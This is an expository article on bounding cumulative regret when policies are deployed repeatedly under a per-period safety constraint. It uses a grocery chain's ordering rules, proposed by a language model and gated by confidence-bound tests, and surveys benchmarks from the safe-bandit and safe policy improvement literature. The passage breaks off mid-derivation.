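# Bounding the cumulative shortfall of repeated safe deployment decisions

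## Repeated deployment, safety in every period, and regret

Repeated safe deployment is a problem in decision theory and in online learning, the study of sequential decisions made as data arrive. A decision maker picks a rule, uses it for a while, looks at the results and picks again. Every rule used must meet a safety requirement, but the decision maker does not know in advance which rules meet it or how good they are. A cautious decision maker avoids bad rules but also passes over good ones for which the evidence is still thin, and using a merely acceptable rule gives worse results than a better rule would have. Researchers look for upper limits on this shortfall, summed over all the decisions. According to Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, the oldest motivation is the medical trial, in which researchers must learn which treatment works while harming as few patients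 as possible.

### A retailer's monthly choice

A grocery chain runs 200 shops. Each morning, a rule sets how much each shop orders, based on its stock and the orders already on their way. Delivery takes five days. Unsold goods cost money to hold, and each sale lost to an empty shelf costs the chain ten times as much as storing one unit for a day. The current rule orders enough to bring stock plus incoming orders up to a fixed target. Other rules might cap the size of any one order, or raise the target before a holiday. Head office chooses one rule at the start of each month, and every shop follows it until the month ends. The owners' only condition is that the chosen rule must not do worse in any month than the rule the chain uses today.

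The example follows InvEvolve, a system in which a language model writes candidate ordering rules, and only those that pass a statistical test on past demand may be used. In *InvEvolve*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 30 product histories from supermarket sales records. For each product, they chose a rule using mainly the previous 365 days of data and scored it on the following 30 days. The chosen rule beat the best of five classical ordering rules in 20 of the 30 cases. In the other ten, a year of records was not enough to find a rule that beat the best classical one over a single month, so the owners' condition is a real restriction.

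### Periods, policies and shortfall

A *period* is the span for which one deployment decision holds, here a month. The *horizon*, $T$, is the number of periods, so a five-year plan has $T = 60$. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the decision maker observes to actions and stays in use for a whole period. The chain chooses a policy each month and places orders daily. The policy it deploys in period $t$ is $d_t$.

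The *reference policy* is one that the decision maker knows to be acceptable and can always go back to. For the chain, it is today's rule. The *value* $V_t(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ in period $t$ is the expected saving per shop in that month: the expected cost under the reference policy minus the expected cost under $\pi$. The reference policy therefore has value zero, and a policy is safe when its value is zero or more. Because safety depends on expected cost, a good rule that turns out to be expensive in one month because of a freak heatwave does not count as a breach.

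Keeping the reference fixed also matters. Suppose the chain instead compared each new rule with last month's and, to allow for estimation error, accepted any rule that looked at most $10 worse. Every step would pass, and after 30 steps the chain could be $300 per shop below where it began. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) prove a similar result for language-model systems that rewrite their own prompts. If the test compares each new version only with the previous one, performance on a category of task can fall by the permitted amount at every accepted change. Comparing each version with the starting level applies that limit to the total loss over the whole run. In their simulations, the worst loss when versions were compared only with the previous one reached 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1.

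The *shortfall*, or *regret*, is what the chain gives up against the best safe policy. Let $V_t^*$ be the value of that policy in period $t$ (which safe policies should count as candidates for "best" is a question of its own). Over the whole horizon the regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( V_t^* - V_t(d_t) \bigr).$$

If the best safe rule would save $500 per shop every month, and the chain saves nothing in the first month, $350 in the second and $450 in the third, its shortfalls are $500, $150 and $50, and $R_3$ is $700. The chain cannot compute $R_3$ as it goes because it does not know $V_t^*$, but a regret bound still limits $R_3$. Slivkins defines regret the same way for the simplest setting, the *multi-armed bandit*, in which the options and their average rewards never change and the decision maker sees only the reward of the option it picked.

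Safety in every period and low regret are each easy to achieve alone. A chain that never changes its current rule is perfectly safe, but it forgoes $500 per shop every month. If it experiments freely, it will probably find the best rule soon, but only after some months with results that the owners had ruled out.

### Why sublinear growth is the target

For the chain that never changes anything, $R_T = 500\,T$, so the average loss stays at $500 a month however long the chain waits. Regret is *sublinear* when it grows more slowly than $T$, meaning that $R_T / T$ tends to zero. For example, if $R_T = 1000\sqrt{T}$, the total keeps rising while the average monthly loss falls towards zero. The total is $5,000 after 25 months ($200 a month), $10,000 after 100 months ($100 a month), and $50,000 after 2,500 months ($20 a month).

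Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, call sublinear regret the bare minimum to require of an algorithm. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, say that a learner without it is failing to learn, and that good learners have regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ or even $\log T$.

Regret can be sublinear even if bad months still occur late in the run, provided they become rare. A chain that loses $500 only in months 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has had about $\sqrt{T}$ bad months by month $T$. Over a short horizon, the constant in a regret bound can matter more than the growth rate. A bound of $5000\sqrt{T}$ is sublinear, but at $T = 60$ it allows a total loss of about $38,700, which is more than the $30,000 the chain would lose by never changing its rule. The bound is lower than the loss from never changing the rule only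 after month 100.

### Three safety requirements

The literature uses "safe" for at least three different conditions, and the regret one can hope for depends heavily on which of them applies.

The strictest is safety in every period with high probability. For a small failure probability $\delta$ that the decision maker chooses, it demands

$$\Pr\bigl( V_t(d_t) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } t = 1, \dots, T \bigr) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

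Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, require each action to respect a limit that the learner does not know beforehand, and they measure regret against the best single action that respects the limit in every round. Amani and colleagues have power grids in mind, where spare capacity yesterday does not help a line that overloads today. A per-period requirement can also allow some shortfall. For example, *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires each round's reward to be at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what a known baseline would earn in that round.

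Wu and colleagues apply the requirement to the running total instead. Their example is a fictional web company that wants to try new page layouts but must at no point have lost more than 10% of the revenue its default page would have brought in by then. Months that earn more than the required 90% therefore leave room for losses in later months. Suppose a business earns 100 a month under its default and uses the default for nine months, for a total of 900. By the end of month ten it needs 90% of 1,000, which is also 900, so it could earn nothing in the tenth month and still comply.

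The loosest requirement limits violations only on average. The decision maker may break the limit, so long as the sum of the violations grows more slowly than $T$. Versions differ in whether slack in one period can offset an excess in another. When discussing this variant, Sridharan and Yoo add up the constraint values, which allows offsetting. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) adds up only the excesses, which prevents offsetting but still permits violations while the learner explores. Sridharan and Yoo show that the average requirement removes much of the difficulty, because the learner can try actions that might be safe and use the data to correct itself.

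The subject here is safety in every period, which implies the other two. If every month matches the reference, so does the total, and if no month has a violation, there are none to add up. The other two do not imply safety in every period, as the business with its empty tenth month shows. The difference also appeared in an experiment in which Hamm and Zhang let a language model revise a prompt that served six kinds of task, and accepted revisions based on average scores. In 13 of 30 runs, some kind of task fell more than 0.2 below its starting score in a version that was in use at some point. None of the 30 final versions still showed the loss, so a check at the end of the run would have missed every case. The experiment used one small model and tasks that the researchers had picked because they conflict, so the frequency will not carry over to other systems.

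The failure probability $\delta$ in the formula covers the whole horizon, which is a stronger guarantee than the same $\delta$ for each decision. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) gives the per-decision guarantee. Its algorithm updates a recommendation system at fixed intervals, and each policy it returns has at most a $\delta$ chance of falling below a chosen floor. If every month really carried an independent 5% chance of a breach, a chain would have about a 95% chance of at least one breach in 60 months.

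### Confidence bounds and the union bound

To apply any of these requirements, the chain has to judge a rule before using it. Here it can *replay* the rule, which means running it on recorded demand to calculate what it would have cost. Suppose the chain replays a rule on one month of records from each of its 200 shops and finds that it would have saved an average of $300 per shop, though some of that saving may be due to luck.

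Hoeffding's inequality limits how much. Take $n$ independent measurements that all lie between $-B$ and $B$, with average $\hat\mu$ and true mean $\mu$. For any distance $r$,

$$\Pr\bigl( |\hat\mu - \mu| \ge r \bigr) \le 2 \exp\!\left( -\frac{n r^2}{2B^2} \right).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $r$ gives the *confidence radius*, the distance within which the estimate lies from the truth except with probability at most $\delta$:

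$$r = B \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

If no shop can gain or lose more than $1,000 in a month, then $B = 1000$, and with $n = 200$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the radius is about $192. The *lower confidence bound* is the estimate minus the radius, or $108, and the *upper confidence bound* is the estimate plus the radius, or $492. The lower bound is above zero, so the data support the rule. With records from only 50 shops, the radius would double to $384 and the lower bound would drop to −$84, so the same average saving would not be enough to support the rule.

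The safety test uses the lower bound. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) contains a simple version, which returns a new policy only if the lower bound on its improvement over the baseline is positive. The upper bound shows how good a policy might still turn out to be, and Huang and colleagues use it to choose among policies that have passed the safety test.

The calculation assumes that the shops' records are independent, but a public holiday changes demand in all 200 shops at once, so the true uncertainty is larger than $192. Hoeffding's inequality errs in the other direction, because it allows for the most scattered data that the range permits, and ordinary data are less scattered. Hamm and Zhang found that the margins it required in their simulations were 10 to 20 standard errors wide, although two were usually enough in practice.

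A single radius covers only one comparison, and the chain makes many. The chain can account for this with the *union bound*, which says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are related. If the chain tests 20 candidate rules in a month and wants all 20 intervals to hold together with probability 95%, it can give each one a failure probability of 0.05/20, which increases the radius from $192 to $259. To cover 20 candidates in each of 60 months, it divides 0.05 by 1,200, and the radius becomes $328. The radius grows slowly because it depends on the number of comparisons only through a logarithm, but the increase can still change a decision. The rule with an average saving of $300 passes at a radius of $259 and fails at $328.

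Slivkins calls the outcome in which every interval holds the *clean event*. Once the union bound has shown that the clean event is likely, the rest of a proof can assume that all the intervals hold and use ordinary arithmetic. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a policy fixed before anyone looks at the records, so applying it to a candidate designed after seeing how earlier candidates scored on the same records needs further argument.

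### Where the shortfall comes from

Even a chain that tests carefully loses something against the best safe rule, for several reasons. Estimation error makes the chain reject or overlook a better rule because the intervals around the estimates are too wide to tell the rules apart. Failed search means that nobody proposed a good rule that month. Tolerance is the margin by which a rule may fall below the best safe one and still count as found, and the chain can lose that margin every month. Drift is the change in demand between the recorded months and the coming one, which makes a rule's savings in use differ from its savings in replay. Learning the safe set adds to the loss where replay is impossible, because the decision maker has to spend periods on actions it already knows to be safe in order to find out which others are.

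## Which safe policy the decisions are compared with

The regret $R_T$ depends on $V_t^*$, the value of the best safe policy. Researchers choose that policy in at least five ways, and the same deployments can have a large shortfall under one choice and none under another. Write $B$ for the benchmark's total value over the horizon. For any two benchmarks $B$ and $B'$,

$$B - \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t(d_t) = \Bigl( B' - \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t(d_t) \Bigr) + (B - B').$$

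Replacing a weak benchmark $B'$ with a stronger one $B$ adds $B - B'$ to the regret of every method. If that difference grows in proportion to $T$, a sublinear bound against the weak benchmark allows linear regret against the strong one.

### Five benchmarks

Let $\mathcal{S}_t = \{\pi : V_t(\pi) \ge 0\}$ be the set of policies that are safe in period $t$. The *best fixed safe policy* is the single policy with the highest total among those that are safe in every period:

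$$B_{\text{fix}} = \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}_1 \cap \dots \cap \mathcal{S}_T} \ \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t(\pi).$$

Sridharan and Yoo use this benchmark. It is also standard in problems where an adversary varies the conditions, and *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) adopts it. The comparison there uses the conditions that actually occurred, even if the adversary would have responded differently to the benchmark action. For example, if a rival cuts its prices because the grocery chain did, the benchmark policy is still evaluated at the rival's lower prices, even though it might never have provoked the cut.

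The *best safe policy of each period* can change from one period to the next:

$$B_{\text{per}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}_t} V_t(\pi).$$

The *best certifiably safe policy* comes from a smaller class. Huang and colleagues admit a policy in period $t$ if its expected saving in replay is at least $h_t = 2r_t + \xi_t$. Here $r_t$ is the confidence radius, and $\xi_t$ is the *mismatch budget*, an upper limit on how far a policy's gain in replay can differ from its gain once deployed. The reference policy always belongs to the class. Writing $\mathcal{C}_t$ for the class,

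$$B_{\text{cert}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{C}_t} V_t(\pi).$$

The set contains the policies whose true average in replay is good enough to pass the safety test even when the estimate is a full radius too low. The decision maker cannot list them, because membership depends on the true average rather than the estimate.

Where replay is impossible, the decision maker learns about a policy only by using it or something similar. Sridharan and Yoo point out that learning without any violation is then impossible unless the learner starts with some set $\mathcal{A}_0$ of actions known to be safe. Data on those actions may prove others safe, data on the larger set may prove still more, and so on until the set stops growing. If $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{A}_0)$ is the final set, the *best reachable safe policy* has the total

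$$B_{\text{reach}} = \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{A}_0)} \ \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t(\pi).$$

Suppose the chain wants to discount bread. Discounts up to 15% are safe, those from 16% to 24% do worse than the current price, and those from 25% to 30% are safe again and the most profitable. If each trial gives information only about nearby discounts, a chain that starts from no discount can gradually reach about 15% but cannot cross the unsafe range. The best discount it can reach is then 15% or less, however long it experiments.

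Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, count an action as reachable only if it meets the safety constraint with a margin. An action is safe if its constraint value $g(x)$ is at least a limit $h$, but their benchmark is the best action with $g(x) \ge h + \epsilon$, because $g$ can be estimated from noisy observations only to within some error. They prove sublinear regret against that benchmark. If the best safe action is worth 500 per round but lies exactly on the limit, and the best action with the margin is worth 480, their regret excludes the difference of 20 in every round.

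The last benchmark is an *oracle that knows the true environment* $\theta$. It chooses a plan $\sigma$, which names a policy for every period, and the only restriction is that the plan must be safe in $\theta$:

$$B_{\text{true}} = \max_{\sigma \text{ safe in } \theta} \ \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t(\sigma_t).$$

$B_{\text{true}}$ equals $B_{\text{per}}$ if safety applies to each period separately and one period's policy does not affect later periods. The two can differ when the periods are linked. For example, a rule that runs down stock in December saves money that month but leaves shelves empty in January.

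The benchmarks are partly ordered. When the two oracles choose from the same policies,

$$B_{\text{reach}} \le B_{\text{fix}} \le B_{\text{per}} \le B_{\text{true}},$$

and $B_{\text{cert}} \le B_{\text{per}}$ as long as the mismatch budget is large enough. $B_{\text{cert}}$ can be above or below $B_{\text{fix}}$, since the certifiable policy may change between periods but must clear a hurdle. In an environment that never changes, $B_{\text{fix}}$, $B_{\text{per}}$ and $B_{\text{true}}$ are all the same.

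### Two seasons

Suppose there are two seasons. Policy A gains 10 in the first season and 0 in the second, policy B gains 0 and then 10, and the reference policy gains 0 in both. All three are safe in both seasons. The best fixed policy earns 10, while choosing the best policy each season earns 20 in total. Deploying A in both seasons therefore gives a regret of 0 against the best fixed policy and 10 against the best policy for each season.

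Adding policy C, which gains 18 in the first season and loses 1 in the second, leaves the fixed benchmark at 10. C's total of 17 is the highest of any single policy, but C is excluded because it is unsafe in the second season. The seasonal benchmark rises to 28 because it can use C in the first season and B in the second. The table also shows the certifiable benchmark at three values of the hurdle $h_t$, with replay gains equal to true gains.

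| Benchmark | Policies used | Total | Regret of deploying A twice | Regret of never changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed safe policy | A, A or B, B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Best safe policy of each season | C, B | 28 | 18 | 28 |
| Certifiable, hurdle 5 | C, B | 28 | 18 | 28 |
| Certifiable, hurdle 12 | C, reference | 18 | 8 | 18 |
| Certifiable, hurdle 20 | reference, reference | 0 | −10 | 0 |

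So the regret of deploying A twice ranges from −10 to 18, although its gain is always 10.

If the two seasons repeat for $T$ periods and only A, B and the reference are available, the fixed benchmark earns $5T$ and the seasonal one $10T$. A chain that knows the season can match the seasonal benchmark. But if a coin toss decides each period whether A or B gains the 10, and the chain must choose before the toss, either policy earns 5 per period on average. The expected regret against the best policy of each period is then at least $5T$ for any method, so that benchmark is too demanding when conditions are unpredictable.

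A compromise is to let the benchmark change, but only rarely. Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025), in *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints*, compare the learner with sequences of actions that are safe in every round and change a sublinear number of times, such as 10 times in 100 rounds and 100 times in 10,000. A benchmark that follows seasons alternating every period changes too often to qualify. They let the benchmark change partly because a fixed one may not exist, since every round can have a safe action even when no single action is safe in all rounds. This problem does not arise when there is a reference policy that is always safe. Their guarantee limits only the sum of the violations.

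### A benchmark that shrinks when data are scarce

The certifiable benchmark depends on how much data the decision maker has. Suppose again that the best safe rule would save the grocery chain $500 per shop every month and that no other rule would save more. Suppose also that there is no drift and that the chain makes a single comparison with a failure probability of 5%. With 200 shops, the radius is $192, so the hurdle is $384. The rule's saving exceeds the hurdle, so the rule belongs to the certifiably safe class and the benchmark is $500 a month. With 50 shops, the hurdle is $768, so only the reference policy belongs to the class and the benchmark is zero.

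A chain that never changes its rule has a measured shortfall of $500 a month if it owns 119 shops but zero if it owns 118, even though it gives up the same $500 in both cases. Testing more candidates also raises the hurdle, because of the union bound.

Measured regret can be negative. With 50 shops, the $500 rule passes the safety test if its estimated saving is at least $384, which is quite likely even though the rule is outside the class. If the chain deploys it, the shortfall for that month is −$500. In their analysis of search, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that in the limiting case, where the class of improving policies that the search must find is empty, their theory guarantees a safe fallback but no improvement.

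A simple check is to compare the regret bound with the benchmark's total value. The reference policy has value zero, so this total is exactly the regret of always keeping the reference policy. A bound larger than the total does not guarantee any gain over that policy.

### The distance from a provably safe policy to the oracle

Some work measures the loss against the true optimum. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, studied a scoring system that helps a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide which arrested people to release before trial. The system follows a fixed rule, so people with a given history all get the same recommendation, and the records can't show how they would have fared under the other one.

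The researchers take the set $\mathcal{M}$ of all outcome models that fit the data and satisfy some assumption, for example that people with similar scores respond similarly. They choose the policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ with the highest worst-case value across the models in $\mathcal{M}$. The existing rule has the same value under every model because the data show its results, so $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is at least as good as the existing rule, provided the true model is in $\mathcal{M}$.

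Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that an oracle with the true model would choose. Let $W$ be the *width* of $\mathcal{M}$, which measures how far its models can disagree about a policy's results, and let $u$ be the benefit of a good outcome. Then

$$V(\pi_{\text{safe}}) \ \ge\ \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} V(\pi_{\text{safe}}, m) \ \ge\ \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} V(\pi^*, m) \ \ge\ V(\pi^*) - uW.$$

The first step holds because the true model is in $\mathcal{M}$, and the second because $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ has the highest worst-case value. The third holds because the value of $\pi^*$ differs by at most $uW$ between models. The loss against the oracle is therefore at most $uW$. The *Supplemental Appendix to “Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation”* contains a tighter bound, which counts only the differences between models for people for whom the oracle's decision differs from the existing rule's.

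In a numerical example by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the existing rule treats only people at level 10 or above on some characteristic, although treatment would help everyone. The oracle treats everyone and improves results by 4.2%. The safe policy extends treatment down to level 4 and improves results by 2.5%, about three fifths of the oracle's gain.

More records of the same kind would not necessarily close the gap. They reduce sampling error, but the existing rule never treats people at level 2, so the records contain no evidence of how treatment affects them. If a decision maker faced the same gap in every period, the total loss would grow in proportion to $T$. A stricter safety guarantee requires a larger set of models and so allows a larger gap. The Wisconsin data were too noisy to support any change to the system's overall recommendation, so the safe policy kept the existing rule,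 although a much better one may exist.

For Ben-Michael and colleagues the baseline's value is known. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, treat the case where it is uncertain too. Let $\rho(\pi, P)$ be the total discounted reward of policy $\pi$ when $P$ describes how the system moves from one state to the next, let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of plausible $P$, and let $\pi_B$ be the baseline. They choose

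$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi} \ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \bigl( \rho(\pi, P) - \rho(\pi_B, P) \bigr).$$

The comparison evaluates both policies under the same $P$. The usual test instead compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. Suppose a new ordering rule earns 40 if demand is weak and 90 if it is strong, while the current rule earns 30 and 80. The new rule earns 10 more either way, but the usual test rejects it because 40 is less than 80. When uncertainty is large, this test can reject even a policy identical to the baseline.

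The "regret" in the paper's title is regret against the baseline, and making it as negative as possible means securing the largest guaranteed gain. Petrik and colleagues also bound the loss against the true optimum $\pi^*$. With $P^*$ for the true system, $\gamma$ for the discount factor, $R_{\max}$ for the largest possible reward in one step, and $\bar e_\pi$ for the model's average error in the situations that policy $\pi$ meets,

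$$\rho(\pi^*, P^*) - \rho(\pi_S, P^*) \le \min\left\{ \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \bigl( \bar e_{\pi^*} + \bar e_{\pi_B} \bigr),\ \ \rho(\pi^*, P^*) - \rho(\pi_B, P^*) \right\}.$$

The second term is what the decision maker would lose by keeping the baseline. The first is small if the model is accurate wherever the optimal policy and the baseline lead, even if it is poor elsewhere. But the accuracy required is high. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the multiplier is $180 R_{\max}$, while no two policies can differ in value by more than $20 R_{\max}$, so the first term is informative only if the two average errors sum to less than about 0.11.

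Finding $\pi_S$ exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The problem becomes tractable when the decision maker knows precisely how the system behaves under the baseline. The best policy may also be randomised. In one example with two plausible models, each of two actions improves on the baseline by 1 under a different model and by 0 under the other. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of ½. The best provably safe policy therefore depends on whether the decision maker may randomise.

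### When an adversary varies the constraint

A benchmark can also be out of reach because it relies on foresight. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) studies a repeated game in which a decision maker collects rewards and penalties while an opponent, Nature, chooses the conditions. The decision maker must keep the long-run average penalty within a limit. The benchmark, called the *reward-in-hindsight*, is the highest average reward that a fixed action, or a fixed random mixture of actions, could have earned while meeting the limit on average, given how often Nature made each choice.

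They prove that no strategy can guarantee this reward in general. In their counterexample, the decision maker chooses between two actions, here called bold and careful, and Nature chooses between two others, here called left and right. The average penalty must be at most 0.

| | Nature plays left | Nature plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Careful | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

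Let $q$ be the share of rounds in which Nature plays right. If $q$ is at most ½, always playing bold meets the limit, so the reward-in-hindsight is 1. For larger $q$, the best policy is to play bold a fraction $1/(2q)$ of the time, which gives a reward of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2q} - q$. This falls to 0 when Nature always plays right.

Nature can exploit the decision maker's ignorance of what comes next. It plays right as long as the decision maker has played bold in more than ¾ of all rounds so far. If that fraction never drops to ¾, the average penalty stays too high. Once it does drop to ¾, Nature plays left for as many rounds as it has just played right, then starts again. At the end of each cycle, $q$ is exactly ½ and the reward-in-hindsight is 1, but the decision maker has played bold in at most ⅞ of the rounds, so its average reward is at most ⅞. The average shortfall is therefore at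 least ⅛ at the end of every cycle, however long the game lasts.

Mannor and colleagues also find that, with a single constraint, the best target a strategy can guarantee is the closed convex hull of the reward-in-hindsight, which is the highest convex curve that never rises above it. In this game the curve is $1 - q$, so at $q = ½$ the decision maker can guarantee only ½ rather than 1.

The constraint in this result is a long-run average, so the benchmark may break the limit in some rounds and make up for it in others. If the limit must hold in every round, a decision maker who cannot see Nature's move in advance must always play careful, which earns −½ on average when $q = ½$. That is 1.5 per round below the reward-in-hindsight. But once Nature has played right at least once, careful is the only fixed action that is safe in every round, so the regret against the best fixed safe action is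 zero.

Later researchers mostly adopted that stricter benchmark, which Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints*, call very restrictive. They use a dilemma from Immorlica and colleagues to show why the looser benchmark fails. A learner has a budget of $T/2$ for $T$ rounds and in each round can either spend 1 or do nothing. Spending earns ½ each time in the first half. In the second half it earns either 1 every time or nothing, and the learner doesn't find out which until halfway through. The best fixed strategy in hindsight earns $3T/8$ in the good case and $T/4$ in the bad one. The learner's best compromise is to spend $3T/8$ in the first half, which leaves it $T/16$ short in both cases, so its regret is linear in $T$.

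Other benchmarks lie between the two extremes. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) requires the comparison policy to stay within budget over every window of $K$ rounds. A window of one round gives the best fixed safe policy, while a window of all $T$ rounds requires the policy to meet the budget only on average. According to Braverman and colleagues, the regret and total violation under this benchmark can both be of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which is sublinear only if the window is short compared with the horizon. Their own benchmark allows only strategies that spend at a nearly even pace, which excludes the strategy that spends the whole budget in the first half.

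*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) describes another approach, which keeps the strong benchmark but aims for only a fraction of its reward. Suppose some known strategy stays below the limit by at least $\rho$ in every round, and the best strategy in hindsight never exceeds the limit by more than 1. A mixture that gives the best strategy a weight of $\rho/(1+\rho)$ and the known strategy the remaining weight then meets the limit in every round in expectation, because the known strategy's weighted margin is at least as large as the best strategy's weighted excess. Existing algorithms achieve sublinear regret against that fraction of the best strategy's reward. With $\rho = 0.25$ the fraction is one fifth, so a learner could lose four fifths of the optimal reward in every round and still meet the guarantee.

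## One period: the safety test and the bound it gives

InvEvolve, the ordering system of Huang and colleagues, uses a fixed rule to choose which policy to deploy each period, and the rule implies a bound on that period's shortfall. Here $V_t^*$ is the certifiable benchmark, the value of the best policy in $\mathcal{C}_t$. Every policy in $\mathcal{C}_t$ except the reference clears the hurdle $2r_t + \xi_t$ in replay.

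### The deployment rule

At the start of period $t$, the system has $m$ records of past demand and a pool of policies. The pool holds the policy used last period and a few classical ordering rules, one of which serves as the reference. The reference may change between periods, but it is always one of the classical rules. The language model then proposes $J$ new policies. The system replays each proposal and shows the model the result before asking for the next. Every proposal that is a valid ordering rule joins the pool, even if it scored badly.

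To score a policy $\pi$, the system takes each record and subtracts what $\pi$ would have cost from what the reference would have cost under the same demand. The average of these differences is the estimate $\hat\mu_t(\pi)$, and its expected value is the *replay gain* $G_t(\pi)$. The replay gain differs from the value in use, $V_t(\pi)$, by at most the mismatch budget $\xi_t$.

Testing whether a new system is better than a trusted one takes less data if the test subtracts their estimated performance record by record instead of bounding each system separately. *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020) compares two tests for replacing a trusted search-ranking system. SEA puts a separate confidence interval around each system's performance and switches only if the new system's lower bound exceeds the trusted system's upper bound. GENSPEC puts one interval around the difference.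 Because both estimates come from the same data, they tend to be too high or too low together, so much of the error cancels in the difference.

With $r_t(\pi)$ for the confidence radius, the lower and upper bounds on the replay gain are

$$L_t(\pi) = \hat\mu_t(\pi) - r_t(\pi), \qquad U_t(\pi) = \hat\mu_t(\pi) + r_t(\pi).$$

A policy passes the safety test if $L_t(\pi) \ge \xi_t$. Among the policies in the pool that pass, the system deploys the one with the highest upper bound. If none passes, it deploys the reference.

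The rule has to include the reference separately because the reference usually fails the test. Its saving relative to itself is zero, so its lower bound is also zero, which is less than $\xi_t$ whenever the budget is positive.

The basic design appears in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). The algorithm searches one part of the data for a promising policy and tests it on the rest. If the lower bound on the policy's performance reaches a floor the user sets, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". A version for repeated use keeps a list of policies that have passed, starting with the initial one, and always runs the one with the best predicted performance.

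*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar rule to a language model that writes $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. The rule picks the $N$ with the highest lower bound on improvement over the reference, $N = 1$, and keeps the reference if no lower bound is positive.

### One month at the grocery chain

Suppose the chain replays candidates on 1,200 records, one for each of its 200 shops in each of six months, and treats the records as independent. As before, no shop can gain or lose more than $1,000 in a month. The chain makes 20 comparisons a month and wants all its intervals over 60 months to hold with probability 95%, so the radius is $134. It sets the mismatch budget at $40. A rule therefore passes if its estimated saving is at least $174, and it belongs to $\mathcal{C}_t$ if its replay gain is at least $308.

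The table shows five of the candidates. The chain has access to the estimates and the bounds but not to the replay gain or the value in use.

| Rule | Replay gain | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Passes | Value in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on order size | 350 | 330 | 196 | 464 | yes | 340 |
| Higher holiday target | 420 | 360 | 226 | 494 | yes | 430 |
| Separate weekend target | 330 | 400 | 266 | 534 | yes | 300 |
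| Orders tied to discounts | 290 | 170 | 36 | 304 | no | 310 |
| Smaller reserve stock | −20 | 90 | −44 | 224 | no | −50 |

If no other candidate has a higher upper bound, the chain deploys the weekend rule and saves $300 per shop. The holiday rule would have saved $430, but its estimate was $60 too low, while the weekend rule's was $70 too high. The discount rule fails the safety test by $4, although it would have saved $10 more than the weekend rule.

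### Why the deployed policy is safe

The proof assumes the clean event, meaning that every replay gain lies within its interval. If the deployed policy $d_t$ passed the test, then

$$G_t(d_t) \ \ge\ L_t(d_t) \ \ge\ \xi_t,$$

$$V_t(d_t) \ \ge\ G_t(d_t) - \xi_t \ \ge\ 0.$$

If no policy passed, the system deployed the reference, whose value is zero. The weekend rule's lower bound of $266 guarantees a saving of at least $226.

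The argument does not depend on how good the candidates are. If all twenty proposals are useless, the procedure deploys the reference, and the month is still safe. Choosing the most promising policy among those that pass does not weaken the guarantee either, because the clean event covers all the intervals at once. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* also uses simultaneous bounds, because its rule selects $N$ from the same options it has just measured.

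InvEvolve runs a second test during the search. At any time, one policy is the *champion*, which the language model tries to beat. A new proposal replaces the champion if it passes the safety test and its lower bound on improvement over the champion is at least $\varepsilon + \xi_t$, where $\varepsilon$ is the minimum improvement required. Lemma 1 of Huang and colleagues shows that, on the clean event, a proposal always becomes champion if its true replay gains exceed both thresholds by at least two radii. Such a proposal is also at least as good as the reference in use and beats the previous champion by at least $\varepsilon$.

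Only the first of these conclusions needs the two-radius margin, which guarantees that chance errors in the records cannot make a good proposal fail. Any proposal that passes both tests on the clean event is safe and improves on the champion by $\varepsilon$, by the two steps above. At the end of the search, the system chooses from the whole pool and gives the champion no preference.

### The shortfall in one period

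Bounding the shortfall requires the search to find a good enough policy, although safety does not. Let $\nu_t$ be the tolerance, and suppose that at least one of the $J$ proposals belongs to $\mathcal{C}_t$ and has a value within $\nu_t$ of $V_t^*$. Call one such proposal the *found policy*, $f_t$. In the example, suppose the best certifiable rule would save $450 but nobody proposed it. With a tolerance of $20, the holiday rule counts as the found policy because its savings are within $20 of that amount.

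The found policy always passes the safety test on the clean event. Its estimate is at most one radius too low, and the test subtracts another radius, so

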